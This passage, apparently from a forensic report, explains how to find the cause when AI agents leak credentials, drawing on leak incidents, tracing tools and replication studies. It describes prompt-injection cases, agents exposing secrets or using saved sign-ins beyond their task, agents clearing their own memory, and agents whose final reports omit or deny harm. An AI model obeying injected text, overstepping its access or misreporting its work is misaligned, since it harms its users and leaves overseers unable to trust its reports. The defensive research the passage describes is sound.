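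The planted web addresses are weaker evidence of theft than the keys, because software may open a link automatically. Between July and October, systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of requests marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a provider should not routinely store prompts. These visits show that the laboratory's systems processed the addresses, but not that a person read the prompts.

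It is harder to find an innocent explanation for delayed visits. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone opened links several days after the team had sent them under Zero Data Retention, so copies of the links must have survived somewhere. Cybernews quotes Moore's explanation that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop".

Three is the minimum number of compromised providers, because a thief who copied prompts but never tried the keys would not have set off an alert. The experiment also doesn't show that every provider leaks, as Techno-Science points out.

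A customer whose real key leaked this way could have a complete and accurate local log with no sign of the leak. The log would show a normal request to an approved service and a normal answer. The issuer's log would show only that a stranger had used the key. To connect the theft to the provider, the customer would need a canary in the same prompts or a notice from the provider.

Providers' notices can then reveal quite different causes. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* summarises three:

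- Together AI wrote that a coding agent had exposed a repository credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored prompts from June and July.
- Phala reported that an attacker had compromised a server handling requests on October 21 and 22, and possibly until November 8.
- Novita admitted that a routing misconfiguration had sent some requests to MiniMax, the developer of the model, between May 28 and November 11.

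For a customer of Together AI, the leak would have been at a supplier, but it began with an agent. The customer's investigators would need that agent's log to find out whether the agent had followed an injected prompt, and they are unlikely to have a copy.

ENTER.CO also names these companies as the three providers that OpenRouter removed after the experiment. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* disagrees, because neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named the removed providers. OpenRouter still had not named them by December 1. Phala's dates overlap with a theft of about 200 keys that Under30CEO places in the second half of October. The overlap makes a connection plausible but doesn't prove it.

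### Network traffic that the agent's log omits

Outbound network logs show which machine sent data, where it went, when and how much. They can reveal a transfer that is missing from the trajectory log because the model had no part in it.

The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) describes a test of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, by a researcher who publishes as cereblab. The researcher put a file with a unique marker in a project, told the agent not to open it, and intercepted the program's traffic. The agent did not open the file, but the harness uploaded the whole repository to xAI's cloud storage, including the file and the project's full history. The upload would also have included any credential that a developer had committed and later deleted.

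Traffic volume alone would have raised suspicion. On a 12-gigabyte test repository, the harness sent about 192 kilobytes to the model and 5.10 GiB to storage. But cereblab had to read the contents of encrypted traffic, on a machine prepared for the test, to recover the marked file. After a real leak, an investigator is more likely to have only the destination, time and volume of the traffic.

The capture showed that xAI's storage accepted the data, but not that anyone at xAI read the code or trained a model on it.

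Network logs are less useful when the data leaves through an approved service. In Guan's attack on Copilot, the stolen credentials went to GitHub, where the agent's commits were supposed to go. The traffic log would not show whether the agent was obeying an attacker, following its user's request or taking a shortcut. Companies also tend to delete traffic logs early because the logs are large, and an agent on an employee's home network may never appear in them.

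### Records on the machine

The operating system can record which programs ran, which program started each one and which files they opened. These records help distinguish a command the harness ran for the model from a process a skill started by itself. If a skill's script opened the credential file and the trajectory log contains no request to read it, the skill's code is the main suspected cause.

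Process records are weaker evidence of why the model asked for a command. Wiz's analysts inferred a prompt injection from the chain of processes, without capturing the hostile text. That inference can be reasonable when the commands resemble a known attack and the agent takes requests from strangers. But an agent working around an obstacle can also start unusual processes, so the inference needs support from a record of what the agent had read.

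File auditing is often off by default on developers' machines. Automated jobs are even harder to investigate, because the temporary machine is normally deleted when the job ends. Unless the job sent its records elsewhere, the investigator may have only the job's printed output.

Companies also can't see everything that happens on some machines and accounts. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes a case from Glow's PixelLeak research. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent on a developer's laptop published screenshots of billing records through the developer's personal GitHub account. The security team didn't notice because the agent was working outside the company's GitHub organisation. The best records were on the laptop and in the personal account, and a company may need the developer's help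 to collect them.

### The text the model received

A trajectory log shows the order of events, but it may not contain the full context. Harnesses often shorten long tool results or replace earlier parts of a conversation with a summary to save space. The best record of what the model received is the complete request that the harness sent the model's provider at each step.

With that record, an investigator can search for the leaked credential to find where it first appeared. The search should include encoded and shortened versions. If the credential appears, the entry just before it usually shows which call brought it in. Finding it in the record doesn't prove that it leaked from that run, because the thief may have found another copy.

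If the secret is absent from a complete record of the model's context, the model cannot have copied it into a reply. The agent may still have moved it, because a shell command can copy a file or save environment variables without printing them, and an agent can commit a whole folder without opening the credential file inside. The secret's absence from the context therefore doesn't rule out injection or unprompted exposure, and an investigator should also check the commands.

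### Settings and versions on the day

Old copies of the settings and code show whether a suspected condition existed when the credential leaked, but not whether it contributed to the leak.

Grok Build also shows why a program's version number may not be enough to establish how it behaved. On July 13, version 0.2.93 stopped uploading repositories on cereblab's machine. The program had not changed, but xAI's server had started sending it a setting that disabled the upload. Six retests found no uploads to storage. An investigator who installed the same version a day later could have wrongly concluded that it had never uploaded anything.

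The setting that users could see also did not show whether uploads were enabled. cereblab had turned off "Improve the model", which controls training, and the uploads continued. A screenshot of the user's settings would therefore have suggested more protection than there was. The server's reply at the time was better evidence because it listed uploads as enabled.

Model names can cause the same trouble, since a provider may use one name for successive versions. A harness can avoid much of this by saving, at the start of each run, the exact model identifier, its own version, the installed skills and tool servers, and all settings, including those that a server sends. Without this record, automatic updates can overwrite the evidence within hours of the leak.

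### Observations compared with causes

The table rates how well each observation fits each cause, assuming the underlying records are complete. "Strong" means that the cause would often produce the observation, "possible" that it could, and "weak" that the cause would be an unusual explanation. An asterisk marks observations that fit several causes too well to help choose between them. The ratings are judgements, not measured frequencies.

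| Observation | Prompt injection | Software defect | Misconfiguration | Unprompted exposure | Malicious component | Leak at a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The secret never entered the context* | Possible | Strong | Strong | Possible | Strong | Strong |
| The secret first appears in the result of an ordinary call that did not ask for it | Weak | Strong | Possible | Weak | Possible | Weak |
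| The same leak occurs across unrelated users* | Possible | Strong | Possible | Possible | Strong | Strong |
| An off-task call follows outside text that asks for it | Strong | Possible | Possible | Weak | Possible | Weak |
| An off-task call follows a real obstacle, and nothing in the context asks for it | Weak | Possible | Possible | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| The secret is in a public commit* | Possible | Possible | Strong | Strong | Possible | Possible |
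| A skill's own process sends the secret to an unrelated address | Weak | Possible | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Someone uses a canary that existed in only one prompt, and the local logs look normal | Weak | Possible | Weak | Weak | Possible | Strong |
| The leak stops after a software update, with the same settings and tasks | Possible | Strong | Possible | Possible | Possible | Weak |
| A stranger used the credential, and nothing else is known* | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

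Several of the ratings are "possible" because causes can act together. For example, when an off-task call follows hostile text, a defect or a broad permission may have let the call succeed.

The same leak at many companies may come from a shared defect, or from many agents finding similar ways around the same limit, as happened in PixelLeak. An investigator would compare the commands in several runs to tell these explanations apart.

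A public commit shows how the secret became visible, but not why it was committed. Even if the author field names the agent, the investigator needs the user's messages from the session that produced the commit to see whether the user asked for it.

Two observations that are ambiguous on their own can together narrow the possible causes. Suppose a secret never entered the context, and customers with no common tool server or skill lost secrets in the same week. A mistake in one customer's settings is then unlikely, but a defect in the harness and a leak at a common supplier are both still possible. Network logs may distinguish between them, because a faulty harness would have sent the data from each customer's machine.

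### The agent's own explanation

An investigator can ask the agent why it exposed a secret, but should treat the answer as an unverified claim. The model generates its answer from the text then in its context. If the harness has removed part of the earlier context, or the investigator asks in a new session, the model may have no record of the step and still produce a plausible reason for it.

An agent's confession can be a useful lead, but the proof that NordLayer's assistant had read the credentials was in its tool calls. An agent may confess to something it did not do, particularly if the question suggests the answer.

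An agent can report only on what appears in its context, so its denial is almost worthless as evidence about the harness, a skill's hidden code or a supplier. In the Grok Build test, the harness uploaded a marked file that the agent never opened. If someone had asked the agent whether it had read or sent that file, "no" would have been accurate but misleading.

Reasoning that the model wrote before a call is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the investigator's questions cannot have shaped it. The reasoning may still leave out what influenced the call, as the model's harmless-sounding description did in the reproduction of the Cline attack.

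It also matters which run an explanation comes from. Glow published reasoning from a laboratory test in which Claude Code worked on a version of Minesweeper, and calls it representative of many of the affected organisations. The test shows that the missing upload feature is enough to produce the behaviour without an injection, but the agent at the manufacturer could have had other instructions.

An investigator can make an agent's account more useful by asking the agent to identify the log entries that support each claim, then reading those entries. Open questions are safer than leading ones such as "Did the web page tell you to do this?", and the investigator should keep the questions with the answers.

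### Missing and faulty logs

The model's stated reasoning is often missing, because some providers return only a summary or nothing, and some harnesses don't save what they receive. This matters most when the investigator must distinguish injection from unprompted exposure, and less for a defect in a tool server, where the call and its result may be enough.

Companies also remove secrets from their logs, because a log kept for investigations can become the source of the next leak. The attacker who reached Together AI's data, for example, downloaded stored prompts. But if the log replaces every secret with the word "redacted", an investigator can't tell which credential was there. Companies can instead replace each secret with a keyed fingerprint, a code calculated from the secret and a separate key. The same secret always gives the same code, so someone with the key can search for a leaked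 credential without the log containing it. Fingerprints don't match shortened or encoded copies unless the software calculates fingerprints for those too.

A customer who chooses Zero Data Retention leaves fewer copies for a thief to take, but if the setting works, the provider has no prompts to hand over after an incident. The customer then needs its own record of the requests, kept long enough to cover problems discovered late, such as a hostile memory entry that the agent acted on weeks after it was stored.

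Logs can also omit events. In August 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without the usual audit log entry if the user asked it not to link to the file. Microsoft fixed the flaw that month but did not assign it a CVE, so many customers may not know about it. For the period before the fix, a missing entry is poor evidence that Copilot did not open a file. Investigators can look for such faults by repeating the action with a harmless file and checking whether the entry appears.

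A common logging format helps when an agent's work passes through several companies' programs. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for generative AI. In late 2025 these were still under development, but they defined names for the model requested, the model that responded, the number of tokens and the tool called. They also let an investigator link a model's request to the tool call that followed, even if different programs recorded them.

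By default, though, these conventions left out instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results because they can be large and sensitive. A company using the default settings could therefore show that an agent called a file-reading tool at 2:14 p.m., but not which file it opened, what the tool returned or what text preceded the call. Such a log could help date a leak but would rarely identify its cause.

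Even with recording turned on for all content, the conventions had no standard field for who wrote each passage in the context, or for whether a user or an automatic rule approved a call. An investigator needs to know who wrote a passage to recognise an outsider's text, and who or what approved a call to find a broken restriction. A harness can add its own fields for both. Automated log analysis can then search thousands of entries for a suspicious sequence, but it cannot recover unsaved web pages.

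## Can tracing tools find injected text after the fact?

Tracing tools often find the injected text when an attack has succeeded. It is much less certain that they can tell an injection from another cause, because they have been tested almost entirely on attacks. The injected text may be a single sentence in a record of tens of thousands of words that the model received. To find it, some tools score the passages in the context, some follow the agent's steps through its log, and one traces the application's code back to where the text entered.

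### Scoring the passages in the context

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) traces a bad output back to the passages that contributed most to it. One simple method is to remove one passage at a time and measure how much less likely the same output becomes. This is the but-for test applied to text, so it fails if an attacker has planted an instruction twice and either copy alone is enough to produce the output.

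Another simple test is to give the model each passage alone. This finds injected text that is repeated in several passages, but it can miss an attack split between two passages that have an effect only together.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, can divide credit between two passages whether either one is enough to produce the bad output or both are needed. To compute them, an investigator adds the passages in many different orders and averages the change that each one makes. If either passage is enough, the first one added gets all the credit in that order, and if both are needed, the second one does. Averaged over all the orders, each passage gets half the credit in both cases.

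Trying enough orders takes a long time when the context is long, so TracLLM narrows the search. It divides the passages into groups, scores each group, discards the lower-scoring ones and splits the rest in half, until every remaining group is a single passage. Wang and colleagues prove that this search finds all the responsible passages if two conditions hold. The tool must return enough passages to include them all, and the output must appear either exactly when all of them are present or exactly when at least one is. Real models rarely meet the second condition.

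*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the reruns by using attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that indicate how strongly each earlier token influences a later one. It scores a passage by its five tokens with the highest weights, because the other weights are mostly noise. When several passages push the model towards the same output, the model's attention spreads across them and each scores lower. *AttnTrace* therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results.

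The table gives results for questions about long documents in which the researchers planted the same instruction five times. Each method returned five passages of about 100 words.

| Method | Returned passages that were malicious | Malicious passages found | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 17% | 13% | 192 |
| Test each passage alone | 94% | 77% | 4 |
| Shapley values | 68% | 55% | 456 |
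| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 22 |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 22% | 17% | 2 |

An instruction could straddle two passages, so there were often more than five malicious passages, and no method could have found them all. Any one copy of the instruction was enough on its own, so testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM, and it took about a hundredth of the time. TracLLM's extra computation is meant for attacks split across passages. In a test with two such passages, TracLLM and AttnTrace each found 98% of the malicious text.

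Asking the model to cite its sources worked badly. The model tested was small, and a larger one might do better, but an attacker can also inject an instruction to cite the wrong passage.

Companies don't give customers access to the attention weights of models such as GPT-5, so AttnTrace instead runs a small open model on the same context and output. When three copies of an instruction were planted, the small model found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's wrong answers. It might do worse with hostile text that affects the two models differently.

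The researchers tested these tools mainly on wrong answers to questions, where the hostile text supplied the answer. When an agent posts a key, the text that contributed most to the post may be the harmless file that contained the key. An investigator would probably learn more by tracing what led to the earlier tool call that opened the file.

These tools also return a fixed number of passages whatever the cause. If a faulty skill had printed the key, AttnTrace would still list five passages and rank one highest, so a high score is not evidence of an injection. Wang and colleagues partly address this by passing the top three passages to a separate program that detects injected instructions. Used alone, one such detector flagged every long context as malicious, including the clean ones. With AttnTrace, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed up to 21% of successful injections, depending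 on the attack.

### Following the agent's steps through a log

A leak often takes several tool calls, and scoring one output does not show how those calls are related. A dependency tracer links the entries in a log, usually by following data from one call to the next. If an agent reads a token from a file and then posts the same token, the link is easy to find. But one injected instruction can cause several calls that share no data, and a tracer that follows only data can miss the connection between them.

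*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to GitHub. Hostile text on the release page makes the agent register an attacker's SSH key, which lets the attacker log in. The agent then reads the user's email, verifies the GitHub account and clears its own working memory. Between these steps, it continues the upload. The command that clears the memory takes no arguments, so a tracer that follows only data can't connect it to the web page or the new key.

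AgentTracer connects calls through the agent's decisions. It needs a trajectory log that includes the model's stated reasoning, and it must start from a tool call that someone has already found suspicious. In the example, this is the call that cleared the memory.

AgentTracer first cuts the log down to the entries between the suspicious call and the user request that came before it. If several calls match the description, it examines the newest first. It also drops failed calls, because they cannot have been completed steps of the attack.

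It then builds a graph with the remaining calls as lines between points. The points are the user's request and whatever the successful calls returned or created, such as a web page, an email or a key. A language model decides where each line starts by reading the agent's reasoning before the call and identifying the information that led the agent to make it. If the agent wrote that it was adding the SSH key because the release page required one, the line runs from the page to the key.

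AgentTracer next compares each call with what the user authorised. Users rarely list every step, so it expands the request with rules for 11 kinds of operation, such as reading, deleting and sending. For instance, a user might ask an agent to summarise a payroll file if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to an outside auditor. The rules allow the agent to find and read the file, although the user did not mention either step. They do not allow it to send the file itself or to write to anyone else.

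A document can fill in missing details if the user has pointed the agent to it. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the file may supply the payee and the amount, but it cannot add another task. AgentTracer checks each call's action, target and conditions against the limits for each step of the task that the call could belong to. It marks the call as off-task if the call clearly breaks at least one limit for every such step.

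Finally, AgentTracer starts at the suspicious call and follows the off-task lines backward until none are left. In the example, the path runs from the cleared memory back through the account verification, the email and the new key to the release page.

### When a path counts as an injection

AgentTracer reports an injection only if the path starts in content that a tool retrieved from outside. It then identifies the content as the source and gives the log line where it entered the context. If the path starts anywhere else, AgentTracer treats the behaviour as a possible misunderstanding or error by the agent. If the suspicious call was within the task, there is no path to follow, so AgentTracer does not report an injection.

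This rule makes AgentTracer more useful for comparing causes than a tool that always returns five passages. For example, NordLayer's assistant listed its environment variables because a file was missing. AgentTracer would probably mark that call as off-task, but the path from the call would not lead to outside content. If a skill printed a token during an authorised call, there should be no off-task path.

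However, the rule does not require the text at the start of the path to contain an instruction. Suppose an agent reads a harmless bug report about a failed login, decides to print the environment variables to investigate, and posts the result. AgentTracer would classify this as an injection because the agent's reasoning mentions the report, the report came from outside, and printing the variables went beyond the task. Yet the agent exposed the variables unprompted. An investigator should therefore read the text that AgentTracer identifies, in the form the agent received it. If the text asks for nothing like what the agent did, the finding is probably wrong.

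Dropping failed calls could cause the opposite mistake. If an attacker's instruction arrives in a fake error message and the log marks that call as failed, AgentTracer leaves the message out of the graph.

A tracing tool's finding can be correct but incomplete. In the Gemini CLI example, AgentTracer might trace the leak to the stranger's issue, but it would miss the unenforced allowlist because it does not examine the harness.

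### What AgentTracer's accuracy figures cover

Yao and colleagues ran attacks from two existing collections, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, and drew 300 logs of successful injections from each. They mixed these with five months of ordinary logs containing 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. AgentTracer identified the exact line where the hostile text entered in 93.33% of the AgentDyn logs and 95.00% of the InjecAgent logs. It recovered an average of about 90% of the tool calls in each attack.

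They then compared AgentTracer with seven other methods on 100 attacks.

| Method | Attacks detected | Injection point correct | Recovered calls that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 98% | 94% | 93% |
| AgentArmor | 99% | 76% | 54% |
| Codex | 93% | 70% | 51% |
| ARGUS | 95% | 70% | 67% |
| OpenClaw | 89% | 69% | 50% |
| AuthGraph | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| Agent-BOM | 52% | 43% | 46% |
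| NeuroTaint | 98% | 40% | 91% |

Codex and OpenClaw are general-purpose agents that read the logs directly. The others are research tools, and Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of them from published descriptions, which may have put those tools at a disadvantage.

The detection figures are weak evidence that the tools can recognize an injection, because every case was an injection and a program that always answered "injection" would have scored 100%. Finding the injection point is a harder test. NeuroTaint detected 98% of the attacks but found the correct injection point in only 40%, so an investigator who relied on it would often have blamed the wrong page.

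AgentTracer also depends on the model's stated reasoning, which many logs lack. When Yao and colleagues replaced its graph of decisions with one that links calls in the order they happened, accuracy at finding the injection point fell from 91% to 74% on another 100 attacks. They take this as a sign of how AgentTracer would perform without reasoning records, but they did not test it on logs that lacked them. Stated reasoning can also be unreliable, so AgentTracer uses a stated decision only if it matches a call that the agent made.

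In another test, a language model replaced the authorisation rules and judged whether each call was off-task. Accuracy fell to 64%. An investigator who asks a chatbot which steps in a log look suspicious relies on much the same judgement.

Yao and colleagues tested the full trace only on successful injections, which is the study's main limit. They also used 100 logs without an injection, but only to check individual steps. In 25 of the 394 steps in those logs, the agent really had departed from its task on its own. AgentTracer wrongly flagged 13 of the other 369, a false-alarm rate of 3.52%. Because this rate covers only individual steps, it doesn't show how often AgentTracer would wrongly report an injection in a whole incident.

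That rate could be lower, because a false flag leads to a finding of injection only if it lies on a path from outside content to the suspicious call. It could also be higher in real investigations, which start because something unusual has happened. The 25 real departures are more worrying, because they mean that about one step in 16 was off-task with no injection present. If such a step exposed a key after the agent had read a web page, AgentTracer might identify the page as the cause. The study doesn't measure how often AgentTracer would wrongly report an injection when a software defect caused the leak.

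AgentTracer also cannot trace theft by code that makes no separate tool call, such as the malicious weather skill's script. In the Cline attack, AgentTracer might have traced the package installation to the hostile issue title, but not the later theft. Yao and colleagues suggest linking the agent's log to operating system records to cover such cases.

The researchers also tested AgentTracer on 45 injections that stayed in memory or another stored file until a later session. It found more than 85% of the injection points, but the researchers consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

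### Tracing program code to the entry point

An agent's log may show that the agent consulted its stored documents but not which part of the program fetched them. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes ORIGIN, a tool built to find the function call that first brought hostile content into an application.

The paper's motivating case involves GPT-Researcher, a program that researches a question and writes a report. A user complained that one report contained incorrect information. An analyst used the log to rule out tampered web pages and fabrication by the model, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the program's knowledge base. But the source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside data. The analyst narrowed these to 1,518 by matching log messages to the code that printed them, but checking that many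 by hand would still have taken hours.

ORIGIN uses taint analysis, which marks the data returned by each call and follows it through the program's variables without running the program. On its own, this produces a huge map that doesn't show what each part does for the agent. ORIGIN therefore sorts the program's functions by role, such as receiving input, recalling stored information, assembling prompts, or planning and acting. Developers label the functions that exchange data with an information source, which made up 2.4% to 8.9% of all functions in the tests, and ORIGIN uses rules to work out the other roles.

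The analyst can then run a query to check whether stored information can reach a prompt and whether that prompt can reach an action. For GPT-Researcher, this query narrowed the search to about 30% of the variables. A second query between two specific variables led to the call that had loaded the document.

Cai and colleagues report that ORIGIN led to the correct conclusion in all eight incidents they investigated, which involved five applications. They also tried three established code analysers on the same incidents. Even when given the start and end of each path, these tools succeeded in one of 24 attempts.

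All eight incidents were prompt injections or poisonings of stored data, so the results do not show whether ORIGIN can recognise a leak with another cause. In the motivating case, the analyst had concluded that poisoning was the cause before using ORIGIN. Cai and colleagues also exclude ordinary software flaws, such as those that let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges. ORIGIN therefore does not help investigators tell an injection from a defect.

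ORIGIN also excludes agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model chooses each step while the program runs. The source code of such an agent doesn't fix the order of events, so studying the code cannot generally establish which tool brought in the hostile text. Many of the agents that handle credentials work this way. SWE-agent, one of the five applications, is a partial exception. It lets a model choose its tools in a loop, but ORIGIN still found the entry point because the hostile text came in before the loop and the harm happened after it.

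Finding the right call also does not identify the hostile document. The analyst can look up the file name if the log recorded the call's arguments. Otherwise, ORIGIN can only show the developers where to add logging, which will help with the next incident.

### AI readers that guess correctly

An investigator might ask a language model to read the log instead of using these tools. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model doing this bases its findings on the evidence. The test used 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank. The agents were told to cite the inputs behind each action with short labels such as "in-3", and a separate table linked each label to a record.

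In one case, an agent opened a bill and paid it. The bill contained the recipient's account number, and the agent cited a record labelled in-3 as its basis for the payment. The researchers withheld the table that identified in-3 as the bill, and nothing in the log established the link. The correct answer was therefore that the evidence did not identify the cited record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that the record was the bill, which was true but not supported by the evidence it had.

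Of the 64 cases, 28 could not be resolved without the table. Sonnet made an unsupported claim about the source in 26 of those 28, and 22 of its claims matched the full record. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made unsupported claims in 21, and 12 of them matched. In all 64 cases, Sonnet found every earlier record containing the account number or other value in question, so it was not misreading the log in general.

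An investigator without the table can't tell the 22 correct guesses from the four wrong ones. Checking only whether the answers were right would have made Sonnet look good despite this problem. The guesses might also be worse in a credential leak, where many records can contain the same token. Asking a second model isn't a reliable check, because the two models made the same correct but unsupported claim in 11 cases.

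When Yun and colleagues supplied the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases, and Luna did in 21. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels was right in all 64 cases, with or without the table, because it declined to answer when the link was missing. An investigator can use a program like this to find which record contains a token or which record a label refers to, and keep the language model for questions that need interpretation.

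The study covers one simulated bank and did not test human investigators, who may also guess. It examined which record the agent cited, but something else may have influenced the agent. The researchers also tried to test influence by removing suspected text, but the results were inconclusive.

### Logs that attack their reader

A log of a prompt injection usually contains the injected text, so an AI analyst that reads the log is also exposed to the attack. Nakajima's *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, presented at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026, describes 800 trials with four models. Text planted in collected evidence could make an AI forensic assistant report no threat, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the model and the wording of the analyst's request.

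AgentTracer is similarly exposed because a language model builds its graph from the log. Yao and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot alter the log, but an attacker who controls a web page can still choose some of the text that the log records. They don't report testing AgentTracer with hostile text aimed at it. Wang and colleagues did test AttnTrace against an attack designed to evade it, and found that it remained effective.

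An AI analyst should work on a copy of the evidence, without live credentials or tools that can send data out. Even if it finds no injection in the log, the investigator still needs to read the outside text that entered the agent's context before the leak.

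## Can rerunning the agent establish the cause?

Tracing tools search the record of one run for a cause. By rerunning the agent, an investigator can test whether the leak still happens without the suspected cause. The investigator restores the conditions of the incident, replaces every live credential with a dummy, and runs the agent many times, then repeats the runs with a matched control that is identical except that it lacks the suspected cause.

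The effect of the cause is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(leak with the cause) − P(leak without the cause)

Suppose a dummy token leaks in 12 of 40 runs with a hostile comment in the context, and in 2 of 40 runs with a harmless comment in its place. The estimated effect of the hostile comment is 30% − 5%, or 25 percentage points. The two leaks in the control runs show that the agent sometimes exposes the token without any hostile text.

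### Matched controls in ROGUE-AI

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, applied this method to publicly reported agent incidents. In their system, ROGUE-AI, language-model agents read a report, identify the hazard (the part of the environment that the report attributes the incident to), and build an offline copy of the incident with a matched control. The researchers produced 108 replications of 96 incidents, which included leaks, deleted files and mistaken payments.

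At the end of each session, ordinary code checks the files, sent mail and network log to decide whether the harm occurred. The agent's own account doesn't count because it can be unreliable. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm.

A replication has to meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How ROGUE-AI checks it |
|---|---|---|
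| Reachable hazard | Some agent can cause the harm in the rebuilt incident | A deliberately reckless script must cause the harm |
| Harm needs the hazard | No agent can cause the harm in the control | The reckless script must finish every control without harm |
| Minimal difference | The incident and the control differ only in the hazard | Code compares their files, tools and prompts |
| Natural path | Ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard, with no stronger push than the report describes | A model from another company walks through the task |
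| Fidelity to the report | Each element comes from the report or its primary sources, and only neutral defaults fill the gaps | A card links each element to a sentence in the report |

If a replication meets the first three conditions, the difference in harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuilt setting. The other two conditions determine whether the rebuilt setting resembles that of the original incident.

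A control run can easily differ from the original in more than the suspected cause. Deleting a hostile comment, for example, also shortens the context, so ROGUE-AI replaces injected text with neutral text of the same length in the same place. Even so, seven replications had no control that passed the comparison of files, tools and prompts, and five of those seven were among the statistically supported results.

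### The Medicare portal

In September 2026, Australia's government began investigating after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, including one with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In a replication of the incident, agents built on five current models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 incident sessions and none of the 30 control sessions. The harm here is an agent using a credential outside its task rather than exposing it, but the same test works for a leak.

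ROGUE-AI compares the two rates with Fisher's exact test, which assumes that the hazard makes no difference. Under that assumption, any 14 of the 45 sessions were equally likely to be the harmful ones. The chance that all 14 would fall among the 15 incident sessions is about one in 11 billion.

Each of the five models ran each condition three times, making 15 sessions per condition, so the 30 control sessions probably come from two controls. Many replications have a further control that also removes the cue, the part of the setting that makes the harmful action attractive, and the researchers pool the results. An investigator who wants to isolate the hazard should count only the control that keeps the cue. That would make little difference here, because with 15 such sessions the chance would still be about one in 10 million.

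The pooled figure combines results that differed between models. GPT-5.6-luna entered the restricted area in 2 of 3 sessions, so the other four models must have entered it in all 12 of theirs. GPT-5.6-luna then entered it in 21 of 30 more incident sessions, compared with 0 of 60 control sessions.

With 108 tests and a 5% threshold, about five would look significant by chance even if no hazard had any effect. ROGUE-AI therefore applies a standard correction for multiple tests and counts a replication as supported only if the corrected value is below 5%.

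### What the 89% counts

Overall, the five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and caused the harm in at most 1% of control sessions. Almost all the harm in these simulations therefore depended on the hazard.

Wang, Alam and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, but they counted a replication if even one session with any model caused harm. In the main runs with the five current models, 57 of the 108 replications caused harm at least once, and only 32 were statistically supported. Another 39 caused harm later, 23 with older or weaker models and 16 after further rounds of diagnosis and changes, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a missing detail of the product.

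Rebuilding an incident introduces error. A second model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from the same records without seeing the earlier versions. The overall harm rates were close, at 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33, but the two sets of replications agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident recurred. An investigator inside the affected company should be able to do better, because the company may still have the real prompt, settings and logs. It would still be sensible for a second person to build the test independently.

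### Replications that involve credentials

One replication offers an agent a malicious skill whose installer runs the attacker's commands. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 28 of 30 repeated sessions and 0 of 30 control sessions. In this group of replications, running a command from the malicious component counts as harm, so 28 of 30 is not the rate of credential theft.

Another replication changed an MCP tool after the user had approved it. When the harness tied approval to the tool's name, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions. When it tied approval to a fingerprint of the tool's description and checked the fingerprint at each call, harm occurred in 0 of 16. This comparison replaces the weak approval rule but keeps the attacker's change, so it tests an enabling condition rather than the trigger.

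The injection results are harder to interpret. Twelve replications of known exploits against real products caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions with the five current models. But the hostile text reached the model in only 108 of 166 logged sessions, and the other sessions couldn't show whether the model would obey it. Some replications also lacked a feature of the real product. In four exploits, the real product's interface displayed an image from the agent's reply, which sent data to the attacker without a click. An investigator therefore has to confirm that the text reached the model and that data could leave the same way as in the real product before treating a run without a leak as evidence against prompt injection.

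ROGUE-AI never reproduced EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the injected request as an attack and refused. Glow had found leaks at about 300 organisations in which agents pushed screenshots to public repositories, but in a replication based on this behaviour, Codex CLI and Claude Code published no screenshots in three sessions each. These failures don't contradict the original findings, because each shows only that one rebuilt setting did not produce the harm in a few attempts.

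### Rerunning a single step

A full rerun may never reach the situation where the agent exposed the secret. If the log contains the complete context, the investigator can instead restore the agent to just before the harmful call and have it choose its next action again.

Wang, Alam and colleagues reran the harmful step in 208 sessions with the same model, five times with the context unchanged and five times after each of several edits. One edit removed text that an outsider had written, another removed the user's request for the step, and another added a warning. They counted an edit as identifying a cause only if it at least halved the harm, with clearly separated error ranges, and adding a neutral note of the same length did not.

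At least one edit met this standard in 118 sessions, and 62 sessions had several causes. The test may have missed weaker causes in the other 90 sessions because, with five repeats of each version, the error ranges separate only if the harm falls from all five runs to none.

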